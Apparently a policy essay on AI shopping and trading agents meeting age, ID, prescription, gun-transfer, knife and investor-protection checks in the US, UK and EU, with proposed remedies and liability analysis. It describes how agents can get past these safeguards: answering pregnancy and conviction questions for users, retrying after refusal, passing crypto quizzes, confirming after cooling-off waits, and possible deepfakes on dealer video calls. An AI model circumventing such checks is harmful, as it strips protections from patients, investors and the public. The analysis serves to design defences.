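A purchasing agent is likely to give wrong answers about health changes the patient hasn't told it about. For example, a woman's agent renews her prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can seriously harm an unborn child. She became pregnant last month and hasn't told the agent. When the renewal form includes a question about pregnancy, the agent finds nothing in its notes and answers "no". The form is complete and consistent, so nothing triggers a doctor's review. A doctor reading the same form would have renewed the prescription too. But a doctor who spoke to her might have found out about the pregnancy,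 and that conversation doesn't happen when software handles both sides.

If the two systems run on similar models, they can also make the same mistake, as Claudius and its supervisor did over the onions. An agent that is refused can reword its answers and try again many times, without a receptionist who might become suspicious.

The remedies resemble those for alcohol. The renewal system should send its health questions to the patient's own phone and reject answers from an agent. It should compare the answers with pharmacy records, since a patient who last collected a three-month supply six months ago has probably not been taking the medicine as prescribed. If the answers change after the system refuses a renewal, it should send the case to a doctor. The prescription should also be marked as renewed by software, so that the pharmacist knows to ask how the patient is. The pharmacist may be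 the first professional to consider the patient in a year.

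## Weapons: licensed dealers and transfer in person

An American who buys a gun from an online dealer usually has to collect it in person, so an AI agent can find and pay for the gun but can't complete the sale. A pharmacy, by contrast, can post tablets to a patient its staff never meet.

### What happens after the agent has paid

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to buy a particular pistol for under $500. OpenAI and Google keep weapons out of their checkouts, so the agent uses a gun retailer's own website. It compares prices, pays, and chooses a shop near the user's home that holds a federal firearms licence. The retailer sends the pistol to that shop, and the rest happens at the counter:

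1. The user shows government photo ID. Federal law sets a minimum age of 21 for buying a handgun from a dealer and 18 for a rifle or shotgun.
2. The dealer enters the gun's details on Form 4473, the federal record of the sale. The user answers questions about criminal convictions and other bars to owning a gun, then signs. A knowingly false answer is a felony.
3. The dealer sends the user's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs.
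4. If nothing bars the sale, the dealer hands over the gun and keeps the form, so that police can trace the gun later.

About 91% of background checks received an instant response between 2022 and 2024, according to *Revising Firearms Transaction Record, “Form 4473”* (2026) by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers. For the other 9%, the dealer has to wait, but federal law generally allows the sale after three business days without an answer.

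An agent can't complete the buyer's form either, because ATF's *Questions and Answers* tells dealers that they cannot comply with the law if anyone other than the person receiving the gun fills it in. The agency has proposed letting software fill in parts of the form automatically. That seems harmless for an address, but an agent that answered the question about convictions would create the same problem as one that ticked an "I am over 21" box.

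The family's 19-year-old could order a pistol through the parent's account as easily as a bottle of wine, but the dealer would see the date of birth on the 19-year-old's own licence at the counter and refuse the sale.

### Who the "actual buyer" is

The parent might go to the shop instead. The parent would pass the background check, so the sale would depend on question 21.a of the form, which reads in part "Are you the actual transferee/buyer". According to a warning on the form, someone acquiring a gun on behalf of another person is not the actual buyer, and the dealer can't hand the gun over to them. Lawyers call such a person a straw purchaser.

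The leading case concerns Bruce Abramski, who had once worked as a police officer. His uncle wanted a Glock 19 handgun, and Abramski offered to make the purchase because he thought his old police ID would get him a discount. The uncle sent him a $400 cheque with "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Abramski ticked "yes" to the question of whether he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and gave the gun to his uncle, who could legally have bought it himself. Federal agents found the receipt while searching Abramski's home over a different crime. He received five years' probation, and the Supreme Court upheld his convictions by five votes to four.

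In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), Abramski argued that only the person at the counter matters under federal law. The statute refers to a "person" or "transferee", never mentions straw purchasers, and lets a lawful buyer resell a gun or give it away. Four justices dissented on similar grounds. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that under this reading dealers would check and record the wrong person, so anyone barred from owning a gun could send somebody else to buy it. A straw purchase also differs from a later gift or resale because the person behind it has arranged in advance to pay for the gun and take it. The majority therefore treated the buyer as the person who is really paying and is meant to end up with the gun.

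In 2014, Kagan illustrated where Abramski's argument led with the example of a customer who stays at home and sends a hired deliveryman to the gun shop. An AI agent with a payment card and an account on an errands app could now arrange this in a minute. Under the ruling, the courier would commit a felony by claiming on the federal form to be the actual buyer, and would leave without the gun if he answered truthfully.

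By the same reasoning, an AI agent that selects and pays for a gun is fairly clearly not the buyer, because it spends the user's money and never possesses the gun. A user who delegates the shopping and then collects the pistol can truthfully tick "yes". No court appears to have ruled on this, but a different result seems very unlikely.

| Who pays for the gun | Who goes to the counter | Can that person truthfully answer "yes"? |
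|---|---|---|
| The user, through an agent | The user | Yes |
| The user, through an agent | A friend or a courier | No, even if both could legally own a gun |
| A friend, who repays the user | The user | No |
| The user, as a genuine gift | The user | Yes, unless the law bars the recipient from having a gun |

Under the form's instructions, a gift isn't genuine if the recipient gave money, services or anything else of value for it. ATF's *Firearms Transactions and Straw Purchases* (2026), a proposed rule, would add this to the regulations, with exceptions for spouses and for parents buying for children under 21. The exceptions wouldn't apply if the recipient is barred from owning a gun.

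Agents create a new problem when the person collecting a gun doesn't know who ordered it. For example, a man with a felony conviction might ask the household's agent for a pistol, and the shop might then tell his wife that her order has arrived, because the account is hers. If she collects it, she has to sign a statement saying whom it is for, and the dealer may notice if she hesitates. Since 2022 it has also been a federal crime to buy a gun for someone while having reasonable cause to believe that the law bars them from owning one.

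Agents may make straw purchases easier to prove. Abramski left a cheque and a receipt, whereas an agent would leave a record of who asked for the gun, when and in what words. That record helps only after the sale, because the dealer doesn't see the conversation. Dealers could at least compare the name on the online order with the name on the licence and ask about any difference.

### The proposal to skip the counter

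In May 2026, ATF proposed making the visit optional for people buying from a dealer in their own state. Dealers can already sell to such customers without meeting them, but only where the sale is exempt from the federal background check, for example because the customer holds a qualifying state permit. Under ATF's *Revising Non-Over-the-Counter Firearms Transaction Requirements* (2026), a remote sale to anyone else would work like this:

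1. The customer sends the dealer Form 4473 and a copy of a photo ID.
2. On a video call, the dealer compares the customer's face with the ID.
3. An outside company verifies the customer's identity to a federal standard. A passport would be enough, as would a driving licence with a second document. The customer has to repeat this for every purchase.
4. The dealer runs the background check and notifies the chief law enforcement officer where the customer lives.
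5. The dealer waits at least seven days after learning that the notice was accepted or refused, and then ships the gun.

ATF argues that remote checks would verify identity more reliably than a shop assistant glancing at a licence. GrabAGun (2026), an online retailer that supports the rule and stands to gain from it, adds that remote sales should not be compared with an idealised in-person sale. Donald Trump Jr. is a director and part owner of the company. ATF and GrabAGun may well be right about identity, but a straw purchaser uses a genuine ID, as Abramski did, so a better ID check would have approved him too.

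Everytown (2026), a gun-control group, objects that dealers would lose the chance to see signs of straw purchasing, drunkenness or a mental health crisis. Much of the gun trade agrees. *ATF’s Skip-the-Counter Sales Proposal Divides Gun Industry* (2026), from Everytown's publication Smoking Gun, reports that 72% of respondents to a poll by the industry's trade association opposed the rule. One West Virginia dealer wrote that the shop refuses someone almost every week because they are intoxicated or have another person trying to do the paperwork for them. Small shops also earn fees from handing over guns bought online, so they have a commercial reason to defend in-person transfers. Dealers' stories can't show how many straw purchasers get past them, and nobody seems to have measured it.

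A live video call would still stop an agent from completing the purchase unless somebody used a deepfake, a risk the trade association warned about. GrabAGun asked ATF to allow a recording that customers could make at any time, but an agent could store that recording and send it with each order. If ATF adopts the rule, it should require the call to be live and have the dealer ask whom the gun is for.

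The rule may also face a legal challenge. In *Abramski*, Kagan described the statute as preventing remote sales except to a small class of buyers. ATF replies in effect that this limit comes from its own regulation, which it can change. Kagan cited that regulation. The rule was still a proposal in early October, when *Guns, the Mail, and Don Jr* (Figliuzzi, 2026) called the change imminent.

### Kits, ammunition and private sales

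Agents matter more where the law doesn't require a dealer. Kits for making a gun at home used to be the clearest example, since many sellers shipped them without a serial number or a background check. A 2022 ATF rule legally classified some of these kits, and some unfinished versions of a gun's main body, as firearms. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Sellers of kits covered by the rule need a licence and must run the same customer checks as for a finished gun.

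The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court needed only to find that it lawfully covered some products, and it left harder cases for later. Two similar listings may therefore have different legal status, and an agent can't rely on a seller's assurance that no dealer is needed. An agent provider would do better to treat every such kit as a gun, although this would inconvenience some lawful hobbyists.

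Ammunition is easier to buy than guns. Federal law sets minimum ages for sales by licensed dealers but requires no background check, and in most states a seller can ship to the buyer's home. In 2018 a 17-year-old killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in Texas after buying ammunition from the website Lucky Gunner. The victims' families sued, alleging that the site never verified his age and approved the order within two minutes. An AI agent would have passed that checkout just as quickly. The company agreed to introduce age verification when it settled the case in 2023.

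Some states are much stricter. Illinois requires a state firearm owner's card, and New York has required a background check on ammunition buyers since 2023. California has required a face-to-face handover through a licensed seller since 2018 and added a background check in 2019. A federal appeals panel held in July 2025 that California's background checks were unconstitutional, so sellers have to follow court cases as well as statutes. The seller can use the delivery address to see which state's rules to look up. If a seller refuses to ship to that address, the agent should tell the user why and not look for a seller who will.

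Private sales have the weakest checks. Federal law doesn't require an unlicensed seller to run a background check, though some states do. Federal law does forbid selling to a person the seller knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is barred from having a gun, but that rule depends on what the seller notices. If the buyer's agent writes all the messages, the seller sees polite, well-spelled enquiries and may learn nothing about the buyer until they meet.

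A private buyer and seller may not meet at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Proposed Changes to Remote Firearm Purchases and Transfers* (2026) explains that individuals can mail an unloaded rifle or shotgun to someone in the same state without involving a dealer. The US Postal Service proposed in April 2026 to accept handguns as well. It requires tracking and a signature on delivery, much less than Louisiana requires of wine couriers.

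Sellers sometimes refuse. In tests published in 2017, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, tried 72 times to buy guns from private sellers on ordinary websites and failed every time. In many of these attempts, they told the seller that the law barred them from owning a gun. Few real buyers would volunteer that, and an agent wouldn't mention it unless it knew and somebody asked. Websites that list private sales could reduce the risk of illegal sales by requiring both sides to meet at a licensed dealer, who can already run the background check.

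### Knives in the UK

An agent restocking a British kitchen might add a chef's knife to a basket of pans without treating it as restricted, although shops in England and Wales can't sell one to anyone under 18. Since April 2022, the Offensive Weapons Act 2019 has set conditions that an online seller must meet to have a defence if a knife goes to a child:

- The seller has an age-check system that is likely to prevent under-18s from buying. Government guidance says that a tick-box isn't enough.
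- The parcel's label says that it contains a blade and that the courier may give it only to an adult.
- The seller has taken all reasonable precautions to make sure that this happens.
- The parcel doesn't go to a locker.

An agent that normally has purchases sent to lockers would have to choose another delivery method. A delivery company that has knowingly agreed to carry knives for a seller abroad commits an offence if it hands one to a child.

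Older test purchases show why Parliament acted. When the Home Office consulted on the law in 2017, it cited tests from the previous decade in which most of the online retailers sampled had sold knives to under-18s. Those tests predate the present conditions, so they don't show how well sellers comply now.

In June 2022, 16-year-old Ronan Kanda was murdered in Wolverhampton. One of his killers, also 16, had bought the sword online using his own mother's identity. An age check against her details would have correctly confirmed that she was an adult but would not have stopped the sale, a gap that agents could widen. The same problem would arise with the 19-year-old ordering wine.

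The government responded with a bill, put before Parliament in 2025, that would require photo ID and a current photograph of the buyer at the time of sale and let the courier hand the parcel only to that buyer. Sellers would also have to report bulk purchases to the police. The important change is matching the recipient to the buyer, because under the older conditions any adult at the address can take the parcel. Under the bill, Kanda's killer would have had to bring his mother to the door. The bill would also give sellers a reason to ask for a new photograph, which an agent shouldn't be able to supply from its files.

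### What the counter costs

ATF's estimates can be used to roughly calculate the cost of the American system. The agency assumes that a buyer lives 30 minutes from the dealer and spends 20 minutes in the shop, that one buyer in ten has to go twice, and that an hour of free time is worth $26. A purchase therefore takes an average of 88 minutes, or about $38 of the buyer's time, plus any fee the shop charges. Americans buy about 13 million guns a year from dealers, so their time would be worth roughly $500 million a year if they collected each gun separately, and half that if they bought two at a time.

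The agency estimates that remote sales would save $103.7 million a year, assuming that half of all buyers would use them. But in the same document it assumes that dealers accounting for only 15% of sales would offer them. If 15% of buyers used remote sales, the saving would fall to about $31 million. Neither figure includes the cost of any extra guns that reach people legally barred from having them.

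A $38 cost is easy to justify for a pistol, which most people buy rarely, but far too high for a $15 bottle of wine. The full dealer model therefore suits goods that are dangerous, rarely bought and already sold through licensed shops. Ammunition fits only partly, because people who shoot regularly buy it often. Buyers could also collect knives ordered online from a shop that checks ID, but requiring this for every kitchen knife would be excessive when a matched check at the door works nearly as well.

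Sellers of wine, vapes or knives could easily copy one part of this model. Before handing over the goods, they could ask the recipient, on that person's own phone or at the door, whether they are buying for themselves. Some people would lie, as Abramski did, but an agent could no longer answer for them.

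## Financial products: knowing the customer and testing understanding

An order for $200 of Ford shares can go through in seconds without the buyer meeting anyone, whereas an American who buys a pistol online still meets a dealer before taking it home. Age matters less for financial products, because the 19-year-old in the wine example is old enough to open a brokerage account in Britain and in most US states. Regulators care more about whether customers are who they claim to be, can afford to lose the money and understand what they are buying.

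| Check | When it applies | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A customer opens an account | The broker collects and verifies the customer's details | Similar, under money-laundering rules |
| Suitability | The firm recommends a product | Regulation Best Interest for brokers, and a fiduciary duty for advisers | Suitability rules |
| Understanding | The customer chooses alone | No general test, but brokers must approve each customer who wants to trade options | An appropriateness test for complex products, and for crypto also a personal warning and a 24-hour wait |

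An agent does least damage to the identity check and most to the checks on understanding, which work only if they reach the customer.

### Opening the account

US rules adopted after the September 2001 attacks require a broker to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a Social Security number, before opening an account. The broker then verifies these details against an identity document or records such as a credit bureau's. This check works almost as well when an agent, rather than the user, types in the details.

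However, the check happens once, and the trading may go on for years. Like the grocer with the parent's account, the broker knows who owns the account but not who asked for a particular trade, and know-your-agent schemes would identify only the agent. Criminals who take over accounts exploit the same gap. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, includes both account takeovers and deepfake scams in its latest compliance warnings.

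### When the firm's own clerk is an agent

Some firms now use agents to carry out the identity check. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system they deployed for an American consumer credit product. One agent coordinates several others, which verify the applicant's documents, fetch credit bureau data, look up the firm's policy and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. Before it used the agents, the firm handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Afterwards, it resolved about four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers.

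The agents needed logins, but the firm's access system assumed that every login belonged to an employee with a job description. Staff therefore gave the agents general-purpose accounts that could do far more than any one application required. Nobody appears to have misused the accounts, but the firm's access reviews found permissions that no role justified. That is a failure even without misuse, because a regulated firm has to show that an agent could not have exceeded its task.

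The agents also made it harder to say who had decided what. US law entitles people refused credit to the specific reasons, but if one agent retrieves a policy, another interprets it and another combines the results, the firm may not know which step produced the refusal. The firm logged the agents' calls to other software, but not which applicant each call concerned. Guda and colleagues solved this by attaching a case number to every call, which meant altering every tool the agents used. They also prove mathematically that the log can be checked automatically to determine whether a case meets their five conditions, provided that no call bypasses the controls. This guarantees that the firm can reconstruct a decision, though the decision may still be wrong.

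Two other failures had little to do with security. When the firm dropped an extra check for applicants with good credit scores, the agents kept running the check until a person approved the new policy document. About one in nine legitimate applicants could not use the system because it required both a working phone number and a working email address. These findings come from a single deployment, and the firm's records are confidential, but the builders had little reason to invent failures in their own system.

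A customer's agent could leave the same gap in the record. If it asks a research agent which fund to buy and then places the order, the broker's log will show the order but not the research agent's recommendation. A lender at least has auditors who look for that information.

### When the firm recommends a product

Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, an American broker who recommends a security to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. The broker needs a reasonable basis to think the recommendation suits the person's finances, aims and tolerance for losses. British advisers must similarly establish that a product is suitable.

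In both countries the duty depends on a recommendation. If a customer names a share and asks to buy it, the broker can generally carry out the order. An agent can therefore make an advised purchase look unadvised. For example, it might ask a user about savings and retirement plans, choose a fund and send the order to a broker. The broker sees a customer who already knows what to buy, and the agent's provider doesn't regard itself as an adviser, so nobody with a legal duty has considered whether the fund suits the user.

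Foster and Sherman (2026), writing with other House Democrats, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to say by 31 July whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no public reply as of 13 August.

Even when a broker does make a recommendation, the duty protects the customer only to the extent that the broker's facts are accurate. An agent that fills in the broker's questionnaire may report a salary from a job the user has since lost, much as it might give an online pharmacy an outdated weight.

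### A quiz, a warning and a day's wait

The UK's rules for crypto show what happens when a customer buys without advice. Before a firm can sell to a new retail customer, that person generally has to:

1. See a warning that addresses them by name and asks how they would feel about losing the money.
2. Declare what kind of investor they are. Most people declare that they won't put more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments.
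3. Answer questions that test whether they understand the risks, such as the possibility of losing everything.
4. Wait at least 24 hours after first asking, and then choose to go ahead.

An agent can complete all of these steps without its user reading anything. It can load the warning page, tick the declaration, answer the questions correctly and come back the next day, and the firm's records would show a careful, well-informed customer.

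The quiz is a poor test of a customer's understanding when an AI agent can answer it. If it has ten questions with four possible answers each and a pass mark of eight, somebody guessing at random would pass about once in 2,400 attempts, while a current AI model would probably pass first time. People could already look up the answers or ask a chatbot for them, but they would at least have read the questions.

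The wait loses its effect in a different way. A person who wanted a coin on Monday night may change their mind or forget about it by Tuesday, and the rule protects them either way because they don't come back to confirm. An agent will come back to confirm, so the purchase goes ahead unless the user remembers to cancel.

American law has no equivalent for ordinary shares. The nearest rules cover options trading, where a broker must first collect information about the customer's finances, aims and experience, and supply a document explaining the risks. An agent could acknowledge that document as easily as it accepts a website's terms. In *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin asks whether a user is bound by an "I agree" that an agent clicked on a site the user never visited. It advises businesses to make sure a human agrees, for example with a CAPTCHA, or that the user has expressly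 authorised the agent to accept. A CAPTCHA is weak protection against agents that tick "I am not a robot". Express authorisation may make the agreement binding, but the customer still won't have read the risk document.

### How much is there to lose?

The damage depends on how well these measures work on people, and the research on that is mixed. In an experiment published in 2010, Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha showed people advertisements for investment funds with high past returns. The standard American disclaimer, that past performance doesn't guarantee future results, did not reduce their willingness to invest. A blunter version explaining that high returns generally don't last worked much better.

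People are even less likely to read long documents. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Because so few people read such terms, almost nothing is lost when an agent accepts them for its user.

The evidence for delays is better, though it comes from gun sales. In 2017, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states as they adopted and dropped waiting periods, and estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. That is a large effect, given that a waiting period doesn't teach the buyer anything. The effect may not carry over to crypto, since someone who buys a coin in a hurry can usually sell it the next day, though perhaps at a loss.

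None of these studies tested the British crypto rules or involved an agent. But they suggest that an agent does little harm by skipping a disclaimer that people ignore, and considerably more by skipping a plain warning, a quiz that people can fail or a waiting period that changes people's minds.

### Where agents can already trade

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to a separate trading account. In late September it offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model, give it instructions in plain English, and can have it check the market every morning or run a strategy overnight (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

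More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for their own agents, and Robinhood reported that agents transacted nearly 30 million times a day. That is up to 200 transactions a day per account, so many of them may be requests for prices and other data.

Other firms allow agents to do less. The table's sources are The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) for Coinbase, EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, and Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* for ThinkMarkets and Bybit.

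| Firm | What the agent can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Trade with or without the customer's approval | Only the money in a separate account, plus any limit the customer sets on trades |
| Coinbase | Trade and make payments | Limits that the user sets |
| Schwab (trial) | Connect one outside AI model to Schwab's systems | Cannot move clients' funds |
| ThinkMarkets | Place trades through the firm's own agent | Cannot touch clients' funds |
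| Bybit | Trade crypto | A separate account, apart from the main balance |

The German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants, which can analyse a portfolio and initiate trades. In Britain, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

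Banning an agent from moving funds out of an account protects the customer against theft but not against bad investments, because the agent may still be able to put the whole account into one company.

A separate account is more useful, because it limits the loss whether or not the customer understands the investment. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Robinhood's agents can reach only the money deposited in such an account. At first they could only buy shares and sell those they held, so a customer who deposited $500 could not lose more than $500. But Robinhood planned to add other assets, some of which can cost a customer more than the original stake, as could the onion contract that Anthropic's shopkeeping agents nearly agreed to.

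At Robinhood, a warning can also fail to reach the customer. Its *Trading with your agent* lists the commands available to customers' own agents, including one that simulates an order and returns any pre-trade warnings, and another that places the order. The warnings therefore go to the agent. A customer who has asked to approve each trade might hear about them, but one who has told the agent to trade without asking may never know about them.

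The firms' terms place the risk on customers. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) said that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents. The comparison site Finder found similar terms at Webull, Public and SoFi. Public makes customers responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them, the judgement an inexperienced investor is least able to make.

### What regulators have said

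American regulators have mostly issued warnings. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and make decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA has also told brokers that they remain responsible for recommendations and decisions that generative AI influences, as Guda and colleagues note. That helps when the broker supplies the AI, but its meaning for an agent the customer brings is much less clear. Banking regulators have gone less far. Their guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing so quickly.

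FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* also advises customers to keep watching their accounts, even when a regulated firm provides the automated service. The advice is sensible, but many people will use an agent precisely because they don't want to watch the account.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to study AI in consumer finance. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) doubts that a single consent is enough for an agent that keeps acting for months. British firms must communicate in a way that helps customers make properly informed decisions, and Mills points out that compliance becomes hard to prove when AI makes thousands of small decisions over time. According to Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi has said that investors need to understand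 these systems and that somebody must remain accountable.

EU regulators have concentrated on firms' own use of AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms in May 2024 that their management is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The EU's AI Act also sets stricter requirements for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but these now apply only from December 2027. Neither deals directly with customers who use their own AI agents to deal with a broker.

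### Is the agent giving advice?

If an agent that picks investments is giving regulated advice, somebody has to be authorised to run it and has to consider the user's interests. The answer partly depends on the instruction:

| Instruction | What the agent decides | Closest human job |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy $200 of Ford stock" | Almost nothing | Order clerk |
| "Every month, bring my account back to 60% shares and 40% bonds" | How much to trade | Administrator following a rule |
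| "Which of these funds suits me?" | The product, given the user's circumstances | Adviser |
| "Invest $5,000 and look after it" | What to buy, when to buy it and when to sell | Portfolio manager |

Robinhood says that hosting agents isn't financial advice and, Roberts reports, compares it to customers asking the internet or a friend. The comparison was reasonable for the May product, to which customers brought agents that Robinhood had not chosen. It fits the September product less well because Robinhood now selects the models, provides free access to market data for a time and plans to charge for use.

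The opposite view is that the law should look at what the agent does. The US Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that this didn't include publishers of general newsletters, whose advice was the same for every reader. An agent that reads a user's portfolio and proposes a particular trade is much closer to an adviser than to a newsletter.

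It is harder to say who the adviser would be. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) names three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and a firm that licenses it to users. It suggests the SEC may settle this case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation. Foster and Sherman also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an adviser.

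The FCA explains in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that it doesn't regulate general-purpose AI tools, but would probably regulate a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice. This distinction is easy to apply, and it means a chatbot's developer doesn't need a licence just because a user asks about pensions. But a user gets the same recommendation from either tool, and only the advice tool comes with protection. Mills found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, and that few realise they may have no formal route to compensation.

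Regulated firms complain that they can't give the personal help that unregulated chatbots freely give. Mills recommended that the FCA review where its authority ends, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will do so within three to six months, which means by January 2027.

There is a good case for not regulating these agents too strictly. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and some £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. An agent that moved a saver's idle cash into a higher-interest account would do far more good than harm. If every such agent needed an adviser's licence, developers might withdraw the feature, leaving most of those savers without advice.

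The best test is probably whether a company sets up or promotes an agent to choose investments and makes money from it. Robinhood's ready-made agents would meet that test whenever they choose the investment, but a general assistant that carries out an order for a named share would not. A general assistant that can trade and accepts "invest $5,000 and look after it" is harder to classify, and it deserves at least as much attention as one that only answers questions. UK law separately regulates managing somebody's investments with discretion, so a provider can't settle the matter just by showing that its agent never gives advice.

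### Getting the warning to the customer

As with prescription renewals, firms could send the warnings and quizzes to the customer's own phone and refuse answers from the agent. People could still copy the quiz into a chatbot, but they would have to do that themselves.

Asking customers to approve every trade on their phones would be a mistake, since people asked to approve many actions tend to approve them all. A firm could instead ask when the risk changes, such as when an agent first trades, moves into options or crypto, or gets a higher spending limit. Under the UK's crypto rules, the firm would message the customer directly after the 24-hour cooling-off period and cancel the purchase if they did not reply. This would restore protection for customers who had lost interest, because their agents could no longer confirm for them.

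## Who is liable when an agent buys what it should not

Suppose the courier hands the wine to the 19-year-old without asking for ID, and the parent finds the empty bottle the next day. Different branches of the law decide who bears the $15 cost, whether anyone owes a fine and whether anyone committed a crime, so the person responsible may differ for each.

| Question | Branch of law | Likely answer for the wine in the United States |
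|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Contract, payment and injury law | Probably the parent for the $15, and possibly the companies if someone gets hurt |
| Who pays a fine or loses a licence? | Liquor law | The grocer, or in Texas usually the driver |
| Who has committed a crime? | Criminal law | The 19-year-old in most states, whoever made the sale, and the parent if they knowingly supplied the wine |

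The agent itself isn't liable because it can't pay a fine, hold a licence or go to prison. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites the case in describing what it calls the legal attribution gap, where technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

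### Contracts made by software

American law has accepted contracts made by software for about a quarter of a century. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law. Minnesota's version, in the state legislature's *Automated Transactions*, lets two programs form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act*, which Congress passed in 2000, bars anyone from rejecting a contract solely because software helped to form it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

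That condition matters a good deal on a shared account. The order is plainly the parent's if the parent asked for the wine, and plainly not if a burglar placed it on a stolen laptop. The 19-year-old had permission to order groceries, so the case falls in between. Under UETA the grocer can use any relevant evidence to show that an order was the parent's act, including how effective the security was. A mandate the parent signed for this bottle would be strong evidence, and a password saved in the browser would be weak evidence.

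Neither statute makes an illegal sale legal. They remove the objection that a machine formed the contract, and leave liquor law as it was.

Liability is harder to settle when the agent makes a mistake, such as ordering twelve bottles when the parent asked for one. UETA lets individuals cancel after making an error with the other side's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The drafters finished in 1999 and had in mind somebody mistyping a quantity on a website, so it is unclear whether an error by the customer's own agent counts. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* is clearer, since a court may grant relief when two programs form a contract through fraud or electronic mistake, but it is part of a statute on software and information, so it wouldn't cover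 wine.

The older law of agency doesn't help the user much either. In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, states that a computer program can't be one. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly.

This leaves people who use an AI agent worse off than people who hire a human. If a hired shopper is told to buy milk and buys a case of whisky, the employer can often refuse to pay, unless the employer gave the shop reason to think the shopper had authority. The shop can then seek payment from the shopper. If an AI agent makes the same purchase, the shop has no shopper to seek payment from, and the user bears the loss unless the agent provider's terms or a court shift it. Providers' terms seldom do, as the brokers' terms for trading agents showed.

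A court could instead treat the company behind the software as the buyer's legal agent. In 2024 a federal judge let a claim proceed that Workday, whose AI screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. No court appears to have accepted a similar argument about a purchase.

### Whether the user authorised the charge

If the parent disputes the $15, the bank will ask whether the parent authorised the payment. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50. A charge is unauthorised if somebody other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The rules for debit cards are similar, but customers who report the problem late can lose more.

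Both sets of rules cover use of the card or account by a *person* other than the customer. If the agent is only the user's tool, its mistaken purchase may legally be the user's own, and the $50 limit wouldn't apply. No court appears to have settled this either. A signed mandate would help the user. If the parent had set a limit of $40 and the agent spent $60, the record would show that the agent exceeded its permission, however the law classifies the agent.

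Debit-card rules also do not treat a payment as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's payments. A parent who lets the whole household use an assistant linked to a debit card may well have given such access. In Britain the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, less up to £35, unless the customer was grossly negligent, which might include telling a teenager the PIN.

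### When somebody is hurt

The $15 matters much less if the 19-year-old drinks the wine and then drives into somebody. The injured person might sue the driver, the grocer, the delivery company and the agent provider.

In California the agent provider can no longer defend itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. Since 1 January 2026 state law has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The law doesn't make the provider automatically liable. If an agent buys wine and a crash follows, for example, the provider can still argue that the wine didn't cause the crash, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the courier shares the blame.

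The European Union goes further in some respects. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable, meaning claimants don't have to prove carelessness. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The maker can't reduce what it owes an injured person because somebody else, such as a courier, also contributed to the damage.

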